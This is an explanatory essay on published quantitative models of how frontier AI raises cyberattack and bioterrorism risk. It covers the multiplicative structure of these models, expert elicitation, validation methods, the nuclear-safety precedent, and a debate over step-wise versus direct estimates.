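# How published models of frontier AI misuse risk have been criticised and tested

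## The published models and what they estimate

A risk model of AI misuse sets out how an AI system's capabilities might lead to harm, with numerical estimates of how likely and how large that harm would be. In 2025 and 2026 a few research organisations published such models for cyberattacks and biological attacks. The models estimate how much worse these attacks become once attackers can use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

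AI companies already test new systems on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score) and add safeguards if a result passes some threshold. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that this measures capability but not risk. A high score on hacking puzzles doesn't show how many more firms will lose money to hackers, because that also depends on who the hackers are, whom they target and how their attacks unfold. They compare this with aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can check a design against that number. The risk models are early attempts to produce a comparable number for AI.

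### Four numbers multiplied together

Most of the models use some version of the same calculation. The modeler estimates how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. The modeler then repeats the calculation assuming the attackers have AI help.

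Here is an invented case. Twenty criminal gangs practise one kind of online extortion:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $27 million |

The "without AI" column is the baseline, and the uplift is the rise from it, $17 million a year or a factor of 2.7. No single row rises by more than half, but the total rises much more because the four numbers are multiplied together. Errors compound in the same way, so a modeler who sets all four numbers 50% too high gets a total about five times too high.

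The chance of success is often itself a product of the chances of completing each step. If a gang must complete three steps, with chances of 50%, 40% and 10%, its overall chance is 2%. If AI helps only with the last and hardest step, raising its chance from 10% to 15%, the overall chance rises to 3%. Modelers therefore put much effort into finding bottlenecks, because help with a step that attackers nearly always complete anyway barely changes the overall chance.

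The expected figures in the bottom row are easy to misread for rare events because they average over all the ways a year could go. A 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year, even though nobody dies of it in 99 years out of 100.

Modelers define "baseline" differently. Some estimate the risk if attackers made no real use of AI, while others assume that AI stays at its current level. Only uplift measured from the first baseline includes what today's systems already contribute, so two uplift figures can differ a good deal even when the modelers agree on the facts.

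### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 by the research organisation SaferAI, is the fullest worked example of the method. It models nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who tricks a small firm into paying a false invoice to a leading state's hackers stealing weapons designs. The others are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that knock services offline, ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) against small and large firms, and sabotage of smaller and larger power utilities. The paper measures harm in every scenario as economic damage in US dollars.

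For ransomware against small firms, they published the full baseline calculation. They assume 10 groups of about 10 people, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance that an attack works and about $0.8 million in damage when it does, for a total of roughly $102 million a year. They also show how they derived each number. The $0.8 million, for instance, is $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for ransom, based on the assumption that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000.

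In the baseline, attackers have no AI, or AI too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark task the team used. The team had no comparable statistics for the column with AI, so it used expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates, with uncertainty ranges, from people who know the field. Nine cybersecurity experts each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed one another's answers and estimated again, a method known as a Delphi study. The ransomware scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the team had a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) answer as five invented experts.

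The experts estimated how likely attackers would be to get through a given step of an attack if they had an AI able to solve a particular test task and every easier one. The test task serves as a risk indicator, something measurable from which the modeler infers a quantity that nobody can measure directly. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Tying the estimates to test tasks is attractive because the model doesn't go out of date with each new AI system. Someone can look up the new system's scores and read off the new risk estimate, as long as the old judgements about what a score implies still hold.

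SaferAI uses Bayesian networks to derive its estimates from benchmark results. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows from each variable to the ones that depend on it. Each variable has a probability distribution given the values of the variables that feed into it. In SaferAI's networks, arrows lead from the benchmark results to the number of attackers, the attempts, the separate steps of the attack and the damage, so changing the benchmark results changes the estimates for all of these.

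Some of the inputs to be multiplied are ranges rather than single numbers. For example, SaferAI's simulated experts put the number of gangs using AI for ransomware attacks on small firms at about 4 to 58, with about 12 the most likely value. SaferAI handles these ranges with Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values and records the result. It does this 100,000 times, and the results show how spread out the answer is. All the draws in a round come from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about every step stays pessimistic through the whole multiplication. Because ranges like 4 to 58 extend much further above the most likely value than below it, the average result tends to be higher than the most likely outcome.

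In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than at baseline. It fell for ransomware against large firms and espionage by top state hackers, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to how the simulated experts set their ranges. The best AI was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark and an OpenAI system built on o3 on the other, so these uplift estimates apply to attackers with the tools of autumn 2025. A second calculation, for a hypothetical AI that can do everything in both benchmarks, gave still higher totals.

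### Two estimates for epidemics

The best-known figures for biological attacks come from a single-author paper, Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), published by the non-profit GovAI. It covers only the danger that a lone individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti's method has the same structure as the cyber one. He starts from the number of people with various levels of training, then estimates what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would cause an epidemic (about one time in five, he thinks) and how many people would then die.

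Righetti's AI case assumes a condition he calls "AI Lab & Ops Coach". It holds if a randomised trial finds that AI lets an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and if expert judges rate the attack plans AI helps to write as satisfactory. If this condition were met and nobody took countermeasures, he estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the difference at about $100 billion a year.

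His 90% intervals around these figures are very wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline chance and from 0.15% to 13% for the AI case. The intervals overlap, but several of the most uncertain inputs, such as how often an attack takes off, are the same in both cases and push both totals up or down together. Someone could therefore be very unsure of either chance and still fairly confident that the chance with AI is several times the baseline.

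(A reader who multiplies 0.15% by Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths will get 3,750 and not 2,000. His headline figures are the midpoints of simulated distributions, and the midpoint of a lot of products need not equal the product of the central inputs.)

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (generalists with a documented record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their medians were a little lower, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

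For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached several stated capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. With those same capabilities, it fell to 0.4% if AI developers also had safeguards in place and companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen their orders.

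The sevenfold rise in one study and the fivefold rise in the other give each other only limited support. The studies estimate different events under different conditions. Righetti's covers only lone attackers, while the panel's covers human-caused epidemics more broadly. They also aren't fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run Righetti's survey of reviewers.

### Worms, the power grid and a proposal for thresholds

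Righetti also co-wrote GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). Worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, and the report covers those that destroy or lock up data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, which they estimate did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage. They argue that most attackers are held back by the lack of what they call an elite exploit, a way into widely used software that works without the user doing anything. Their baseline assumes no further improvement in AI. Their uplift case supposes that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work, and that anyone can download the AI, with no safeguards. Expected damage then rises by roughly $1–10 billion a year. Direct estimates, in which people judged the total without breaking it into steps,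 put the risk at three to five times the baseline. These numbers come from a small survey, with 17 to 21 respondents in each wave, that predates Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which brought a large jump in AI's ability to write exploits.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026) estimates how large an attack would have to be to cause $100 billion in damage. Attackers would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week, which is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. The analysts looked for a single bottleneck that AI could remove, like the one in the worm report, but didn't find one. Attackers seem to be limited by the organisation it takes to hit dozens or hundreds of targets in a coordinated way. GovAI therefore concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly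 safeguards aimed specifically at grid attacks, and that a $10 billion attack, which looks qualitatively easier, may be a more useful one.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, sets out a method for determining when cyber risk from AI becomes intolerable. Jackson, Raman and colleagues find that the thresholds companies have published mostly lack a specific account of how harm would come about. They propose building Bayesian networks that combine different kinds of evidence, such as benchmark scores, the results of simulated attacks and reports of what criminals are doing, and updating them as new evidence comes in. They use fraudulent emails and messages as a case study, but deliberately do not set a single definitive threshold.

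### What a critic can dispute

Most of these models multiply a series of judgements together, so objections to them concern the inputs, the structure and scope, or the outputs. It helps to separate these because answering one kind of objection often doesn't answer another.

A critic who disputes an input accepts the chain but wants a different number in it. Righetti's baseline assumes that about three of every 100 million people with a science degree would try to make such a virus in a given year. A critic who thinks the figure is 30 can enter it and recalculate in the online copy of the model that Righetti points readers to. His reviewers in effect did the same when they filled in his parameters themselves.

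A model's structure and scope determine which estimates it includes and how it combines them. SaferAI's models assume that each step of an attack either works or fails, and that the attacker needs every step to work. They do not account for defenders improving their protection in response. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this about their own work. A critic could accept every estimate in the nine scenarios and still reject the total, because real attackers find ways round a failed step or because the scenarios leave out the most important attack.

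Critics can also check a model's total against something outside the model, such as recorded losses or an estimate reached by another method. The total can be wrong even when every part of it looked reasonable, or about right because two bad inputs cancelled out. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues count exposure to this kind of check among the advantages of using numbers. They write that a model is easy to review if it predicts ten times the baseline damage and the yearly figures for real-world harm don't move. This requires yearly figures good enough to show the difference.

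## Why the headline estimates are hard to test

The simplest objection to the headline totals is that nobody can find out whether they are wrong. A sceptic could check SaferAI's figure for ransomware against small firms by counting the victims over a year, given good records. That wouldn't work for the epidemic estimates, because an epidemic probably won't happen next year whichever estimate is right, so a year without one wouldn't show which was right.

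### What a quiet year shows

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. Suppose AI has reached those capabilities. Anna thinks AI made no difference, so the chance is still 0.3%, while Ben accepts the panel's 1.5%.

Suppose a year passes without an epidemic. The chance of this was 99.7% if Anna is right and 98.5% if Ben is right. The first probability divided by the second, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.012. An onlooker should multiply the odds that Anna rather than Ben is right by this ratio. Someone who began by thinking them equally likely to be right should now give Anna a 50.3% chance.

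Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by 1.012. After ten of them, the onlooker thinks there is a 53% chance that Anna is right. Shifting the odds by a factor of 10, which many statisticians would count as strong evidence, takes about 190 quiet years in a row.

A single epidemic would shift the odds towards Ben by a factor of 5, because he gave it five times the chance that Anna did. An onlooker who started out neutral would still give Anna a one-in-six chance of being right, and it would take about 133 quiet years to shift the odds back. Righetti's two figures for lone attackers, 0.15% and 1.0%, are also hard to tell apart. It would take about 270 quiet years to shift the odds towards the lower figure by a factor of 10, and a single epidemic would shift them towards the higher one by a factor of 6.7.

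Nobody will get 190 comparable years anyway, because Ben's 1.5% applies to a particular state of AI, DNA screening and medicine, all of which may look different in five years. An industry can run a thousand similar machines for one year and get a thousand machine-years of evidence, but there is only one world in which to watch for a global epidemic, so each year gives one observation. If an epidemic did come, investigators would also have to establish that AI had helped to cause it, since people could cause one without AI.

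Estimates for ransomware against small firms are easier to test because attacks are frequent. SaferAI's baseline has 2,000 attacks a year, of which 6.4%, or 128, succeed. If attacks were independent, chance alone would keep the yearly number of successes between about 106 and 150 in 19 years out of 20. If AI raised the success rate by half, to 9.6%, the expected number would be 192, far outside that range, and one year of complete records would be enough to detect the change. Real attacks aren't independent, since a gang that finds a good way in will use it on many firms, so real counts vary more than this. Even so, a few years of data could be enough to test a ransomware estimate, whereas a few centuries would not be enough for epidemics.

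That assumes complete records, which nobody has. Loss data is patchy, so backtesting, or running a model on past conditions, is hard even here. Better records wouldn't solve another problem, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that draws on a workshop with 22 experts. As attackers work AI into their operations in ways that outsiders can't see, it becomes harder to find attacks made without it. Yearly losses can therefore test a model's estimate of losses with AI, but not its estimate of uplift, which is the difference between those losses and what they would have been without AI. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the only way to measure this difference may be to recruit people for a study and give AI to some of them.

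### Checking parts of a model

Jackson and colleagues include several people who build AI risk models themselves, at SaferAI and in the Berkeley group, so much of their paper is self-criticism. The standard way to check a risk model's accuracy is retrospective validation, which compares its predictions with what happened. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that the AI models describe haven't happened, and records of near misses are poor. Jackson and colleagues accept that nobody can show a model to be valid without comparing it with outcomes, and that waiting for these outcomes would defeat the purpose of models meant to help people avoid them. The workshop didn't resolve this problem. They warn that without agreed standards the field may end up with "risk models of dubious value".

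What they propose instead is partial validation, which tests one component of a model and leaves the rest alone. For example, researchers could give some novice hackers unrestricted use of an AI system, set them a challenge and compare their results with those of novices without it. The modeler then checks the measured difference against the number in the model before feeding it in. (A randomised laboratory trial has since done something similar for one input to the biological estimates.)

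Trials can test a model's inputs about people's abilities, but not those about their intentions. Righetti's "AI Lab & Ops Coach" condition can be tested this way because its definition includes a randomised trial. But his total also depends on how many people would try to make a virus in a given year. No experiment with volunteers can measure that, so his figure is a guess. If it is ten times too low, the total is too, even if every laboratory input is right.

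Workshop participants also proposed measures of internal quality for cases where outcome data are missing. One is sensitivity analysis, in which the modeler varies an input over its plausible range and checks how much the total changes. If it hardly changes, an error in that input matters little. In a model that multiplies its inputs, doubling any of them doubles the total, so the inputs with the proportionally widest plausible ranges matter most. SaferAI's range of 4 to 58 gangs can alone change the ransomware total more than fourteenfold, while a step that attackers complete between 90% and 99% of the time can change it by only a tenth.

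The other measure uses Shapley values, which divide a change in the total among the inputs that produced it. The modeler switches the inputs from their "without AI" to their "with AI" values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each switch contributes. If a second group of experts supplies different numbers and the ranking of inputs stays the same, the model is at least coherent. It could still be wrong, since both groups may share a mistake. Jackson and colleagues claim only that these measures make a model less vulnerable to bad inputs and show where its uncertainty lies.

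They think it is more practical to keep a register of assumptions, with the evidence for each and the modeler's confidence in it. Someone then watches for news that undermines an entry and updates the model accordingly. This would be useful for Halstead and Righetti's worm estimates, because their survey predates Claude Mythos and the workshop paper lists the release of a much more capable system among the triggers for an update. The participants couldn't agree on how often models need updating, but most thought they should be updated in response to new evidence as well as on a schedule.

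### Seven kinds of validity

The January 2026 Berkeley paper on thresholds by Jackson and colleagues addresses the same problem for Bayesian networks. No dataset of "intolerable" AI risks exists to compare a network with, and they think it isn't enough to ask experts whether they broadly agree with the network. So they turn to *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* (2013) by Pitchforth and Mengersen, who had faced the same difficulty when modeling how long passengers take to get through Australian airports. Pitchforth and Mengersen borrowed seven tests from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence.

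| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the model fit what the field already knows? | The arrows in a cyberattack model follow the sequence of steps in established accounts of attacks |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? | Baggage delivery time is in the airport model and affects the time spent collecting bags by about the right amount |
| Content | Does it include everything relevant and nothing else? | A model of AI-enabled hacking covers the deception of staff as well as the discovery of software flaws |
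| Concurrent | Do its results move with another measure of the same thing? | Its risk estimates go up and down with the results of simulated attacks |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | The airport model looks like a model of cargo passing through a seaport |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of unrelated systems? | The airport model looks unlike a model of students' progress through school |
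| Predictive | Do its results match how the real system behaves? | Fed only with data from before a known AI-run espionage campaign, a cyber model gives such a campaign a substantial probability |

Pitchforth and Mengersen rate face validity the weakest of the seven kinds of validity, although modelers use it most. Experts who judge a network they built will rarely find fault with it. The remedy is to hold some experts back from building the model and show them the finished version. Righetti partly did this by having outside reviewers fill in his parameters, but he had already chosen the structure, so their answers test his inputs better than they test his chain of steps.

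The modeler can also test discriminant validity by showing experts the real network among several plausible variants and asking them to pick it out. If they can't, the details that distinguish the real model from the variants probably don't rest on anything the experts know. These tests don't require a catastrophe, and trying them on the published AI models would take little effort.

A few tests within the predictive group don't need outcomes either. In an extreme-conditions test, the modeler sets an input to a value where the answer is obvious. With no passengers, the airport model must show none processed. An AI misuse model with no attackers must show no damage, but any model that multiplies by the number of attackers will pass that test. Checking whether the results change in a sensible direction reveals more. One would not expect better tools to make attackers less dangerous when defences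 stay fixed, yet two of SaferAI's nine scenarios gave that result, partly because of the ranges that the simulated experts gave. This check exposed a weakness in the model's inputs without any data on real losses.

The full predictive test is harder. The Berkeley group suggests checking whether an existing network would have predicted recent incidents, such as the campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which, according to the AI company Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. But a network gives probabilities, and if it had given that campaign a 20% chance, the campaign's occurrence wouldn't show that 20% was right. Testing the probabilities takes many predictions and many outcomes, and most years pass without a rare event. Where data are lacking, Pitchforth and Mengersen allow a comparison with a second, hypothetical model, which the modeler might build from case studies.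 Agreement between the two models would then show only that two sets of beliefs match.

Pitchforth and Mengersen describe validity as something that builds up gradually, with no single test that a model conclusively passes. This seems a fair standard for judging a model's account of how attacks happen, but it is much less useful for judging its estimate of the total risk. A model could fit the literature, satisfy independent experts, include every relevant variable and resemble related models, and still put the risk at 1.5% when it is really 0.3%.

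Agreement between separate models may help more with choosing between safeguards than with estimating total damage. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues gives the example of two models that have very different estimates of yearly damage but rank the same three safeguards in the same order. A government could use the ranking to decide which safeguard to fund first, but it would still need the disputed damage figure to decide whether any of them is worth its cost.

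### The case against using such numbers in policy

The most developed argument that governments shouldn't use such probabilities at all is about the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, a more extreme danger than misuse. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) find only three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate of that chance to a sceptic.

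A forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first is to use past cases, as a car insurer uses the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory of how the thing works. This is possible for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and can use physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. The third is to rely on the judgement of a forecaster with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers", and note that they vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put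 it at 0.38%.

They argue that a good forecasting record can't show whether someone's estimates of rare events are accurate. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one commonly used scoring rule and about a trillion under another, because the second forecaster's habit affects only one forecast in a hundred and barely lowers her score when it does. Underestimates are penalised much more heavily. Under one of those rules, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone unsure of a small probability has a reason to report the high end of her range.

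How much of this criticism applies to misuse depends on the harm. There are many past cases of ransomware and online fraud, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting harms of that kind. They also think forecasts of AI benchmarks and economic effects can be useful, because forecasters can build a relevant record. Their objection about missing past cases does apply to the engineered epidemic and the $100 billion grid attack. Their Pascal's wager argument, that some people treat extinction as so bad that any probability of it outweighs every other concern, doesn't apply to the misuse models, which estimate finite numbers of deaths and dollars.

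The complaint about unexplained guesses applies only in part, because readers can see how a risk model reaches its total. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask that forecasts come with a clear account of the process and the evidence. A minister can see that Righetti's total rests on an assumption of three would-be attackers per 100 million science graduates, and can ask where the three came from. The answer is mostly a judgement, so the guesswork is now in the inputs rather than the total.

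Their argument about track records applies fully here. The baselines for epidemics are between 0.1% and 0.3% a year, a range in which a forecaster's score never reveals a habit of overstating small chances. Such overstatement matters more for the absolute numbers than for the multiplier. If Righetti's estimated chances with and without AI are both ten times too high, AI still multiplies the risk by about seven, but the yearly cost of the added risk falls from $100 billion to $10 billion. A government comparing the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents needs the absolute number.

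The original essay soon drew replies. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), written by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus in a personal capacity, argues that assigning probabilities to such events is useful in general and potentially useful for policy. A reader who commented under the original essay made a point that seems to me better, that uncertainty is a reason to doubt low estimates as well as high ones.

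If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's later claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. Likewise for misuse, doubts about Ben's 1.5% don't make Anna's 0.3% reliable, and a government that ignores both numbers is still acting on some view of the risk.

More data on past harm can't settle the question either. The blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths from AI so far would describe today's technology, while the worry is about later technology. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but argues that policymakers can use other tools for expressing uncertainty instead of asking for probabilities. Lohn also co-wrote the workshop paper, so not everyone who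 doubts these numbers opposes the modeling.

### The precedent from nuclear safety

Modelers at SaferAI respond by citing the history of nuclear safety. The case for reactor safety once rested on physical barriers that were supposed to contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a core meltdown in a large reactor could breach them. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very improbable, which required estimating their probability.

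The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400 after its report number, in 1975. It was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex machine. A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first mishap, such as a loss of cooling water, and branches forwards according to whether each safety system works. By assigning a probability to each branch, an analyst can calculate how often the mishap ends in disaster.

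In 1978 a review group appointed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission criticised WASH-1400, the commission's study of reactor safety. The group reported that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and that the study had understated its uncertainty. The commission withdrew part of its support for the study in January 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with a minor fault in the water supply. A valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had found that seemingly minor events like these contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures that regulators had concentrated on.

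SaferAI's modelers conclude that a risk model can be worth building before anyone can confirm its totals, because the work makes the builders write down their assumptions and shows them which steps matter. They say they have not yet tested their nine cyber models against incident data, and that nobody should use the estimates directly for decisions without further validation.

Three Mile Island is good evidence for the study's ranking of accident types, but it did not settle the dispute over the total. If AI misuse follows the same pattern, the models' claims about bottlenecks deserve the most attention, such as Halstead and Righetti's view that the lack of an elite exploit holds back most would-be makers of destructive worms. That claim could be right even if their dollar figures are off by a factor of ten, and evidence for or against it could come much sooner.

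The pattern may not repeat with AI. Jackson and colleagues say they take inspiration from WASH-1400, but they also explain why its method fits AI badly. The method assumes that analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail. A reactor has known parts and a limited range of operating conditions, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and its failures may not look like failures. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, trace the difference to how developers make AI systems. Developers fit billions or trillions of internal values to data, without a blueprint showing what each part does.

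Misuse adds a difficulty that reactors and badly behaved AI models don't present in the same way, because attackers who find the documented routes well guarded will look for others. A list of attack scenarios can therefore go out of date partly because defenders acted on it. Reactor analysts could also measure failure rates for many branches of the tree, since ordinary pumps and valves fail often enough. Models of AI misuse risk rely on judgement for most of the equivalent rates.

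Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They think AI needs the same combination, but its opacity makes the fixed guarantees hard to give. An AI regulator would therefore rely more on the probabilities than a nuclear regulator does, with less evidence to support them.

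One adaptation, by Wisakanto and colleagues, is meant to compensate for the missing list by having assessors work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and tools, and the areas of life it could affect, tracing how each might lead to harm. They record risk in bands, which take less evidence to support than a point probability. For cyberattacks, modelers can also check their scenarios against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological attacks, so someone reviewing an epidemic model has no outside list to check for routes it omits.

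## Disputes over model structure

Even with a complete list of attack routes, a modeler must still decide how to break each route into steps and how to combine the experts' answers. SaferAI asks experts about one step at a time and combines their answers itself. In 2026 Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, questioned this approach in a public exchange with Jakub Kryś, who co-wrote SaferAI's cyber models. Roger suspected that SaferAI would estimate total damage better by asking the experts for it directly.

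### Asking about steps or about totals

SaferAI's experts judge each step from the benchmark tasks that an AI can solve. Roger would instead show them the AI system, tell them everything it can do, and ask how much damage they expect in a year. He thought this approach had the clearest advantage when experts know far more about a system than its benchmark scores, which he considers a poor guide to the likely impact of Claude Mythos. But he guessed that the direct question would work better even if SaferAI described the AI in full at every step.

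Kryś replied that experts at SaferAI's workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about and had reached agreement on them more easily. He also cited an elicitation textbook that points to studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996 in favour of breaking a quantity into parts, but warned that the studies are old and may not apply to models like his. Halstead and Righetti, who used both approaches in their worm report, found support for each side in the forecasting literature. Breaking a question up has sometimes improved accuracy, but simple models generally match or beat complex ones, especially when data are sparse.

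Roger thought ease of agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If the experts agree on every narrow answer but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the answers fit together, which SaferAI hasn't asked them about. The published total would then depend on the organisers' way of combining the answers, which most of the experts might reject, and the range around the total wouldn't reflect that disagreement.

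SaferAI's rules for combining experts' answers show how much a model's structure can affect its results. Murray and colleagues divide attacks using the 14 "tactics" in MITRE ATT&CK, which are objectives such as getting into a network or spreading inside it. They split some tactics into techniques, which are specific ways to achieve the objective, and then choose one of three rules to combine them. That choice can change a tactic's estimated success rate even when every expert agrees on the techniques, for example that one works 30% of the time and the other 40%.

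| Rule | When it applies | Chance of getting through the step |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Attackers need both techniques to work | 12% |
| CHOICE | Attackers need one, and can try only one | 30–40%, depending on which they try |
| OR | Attackers need one, and can try both | 58% |

The AND and OR rows assume that the two techniques succeed or fail independently. The chance of getting through the step varies almost fivefold depending on the rule, although the experts agree on both numbers. An expert who thinks attackers can try both techniques can't express this by changing the 30% or the 40%. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each of SaferAI's baseline models in full, which gives some protection against a bad choice of rule, but a single reviewer can't show how much experts disagree about the structure.

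Kryś argued that experts who disagree about a total may be picturing different things, since they often interpret even narrow questions differently. SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against small firms has 128 successful attacks a year, each costing about $165,000 in ransom and $650,000 in recovery. Someone who takes "damage" to mean ransom would put the yearly total at $21 million, while someone who includes recovery would say $104 million. The two agree on every fact about ransomware, but the average of their estimates would answer neither question. Kryś said narrow questions make it easier to get everyone to consider the same scenario, so that the remaining differences reflect real disagreement.

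He conceded that letting experts interpret a scenario for themselves might have value, because averaging their answers would also average over many assumptions about how the future will go. He had no good counterargument, and SaferAI hadn't tested the idea. Whether it helps probably depends on what the experts interpret differently. If one expects firms to install security updates quickly and another doesn't, that is real uncertainty, which the average should include. If they differ over whether recovery costs count as damage, the organisers should have defined "damage", which they can do just as well in a direct question. So Kryś's argument is stronger against vague direct questions than against direct questions in general.

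### What the steps are good for

Kryś's other defence holds even if direct estimates turn out to be more accurate. Besides the size of the risk, he wants to know where it comes from, which a total alone doesn't show, because this helps people decide which safeguards to build and which tests to run.

SaferAI calculates each step's share of an attack's difficulty by dividing the logarithm of that step's chance of success by the logarithm of the overall chance. In an attack whose three steps have chances of 50%, 40% and 10%, the shares are about 18%, 23% and 59%. In the ransomware scenario that human experts estimated, attackers without AI had more trouble gaining higher privileges on a machine than moving from one machine to another. With the best AI of late 2025, moving between machines was the harder step. A firm deciding what to protect could use that result even if it distrusted the dollar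 figures.

Roger wanted experts to explain their predictions, with explicit calculations where useful, so that other people could check them. But he objected to taking the product of the narrow answers as the best estimate of the total. He preferred to use those answers as evidence in a broader judgement that also covers whatever the chain of steps leaves out, such as defenders' reactions. Halstead and Righetti describe a similar trade-off. A step model lays out the reasoning and shows which disagreements matter and where an experiment would help. A direct estimate can include the respondent's doubts about the model itself, and it takes less of each respondent's time, so researchers can survey more people.

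Kryś eventually conceded that it wasn't clear whether SaferAI loses the benefit of asking narrow questions when it combines the answers. He also said that relying on two benchmarks was probably the approach's main limitation, and that some experts thought a given test task had little to do with the step they had to judge. Roger said that he didn't know the field well and wasn't confident.

Neither of them had tested which approach gives more accurate totals for AI misuse. Kryś said SaferAI would like to use both and check the step models against direct estimates, but that it lacked the time and the money to pay experts. Estimating one scenario with human experts had taken eight weeks and cost $10,000.

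### When factors move together

SaferAI treats its risk factors as independent, meaning that knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the others. Kryś also named this as a limitation, and it matters for every model that multiplies ranges. The average of a product equals the product of the averages if the factors are independent, but the two can be far apart if they aren't.

Suppose four factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 10, so each averages 5.5. If they are independent, their product averages 5.5⁴, or about 915. If they move together, so that either all four are 1 or all four are 10, the product is equally likely to be 1 or 10,000 and averages about 5,000.

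| Product | Chance if the factors are independent | Chance if they move together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 50% |
| 10 | 25% | 0% |
| 100 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 6.25% | 50% |
| Average | about 915 | about 5,000 |

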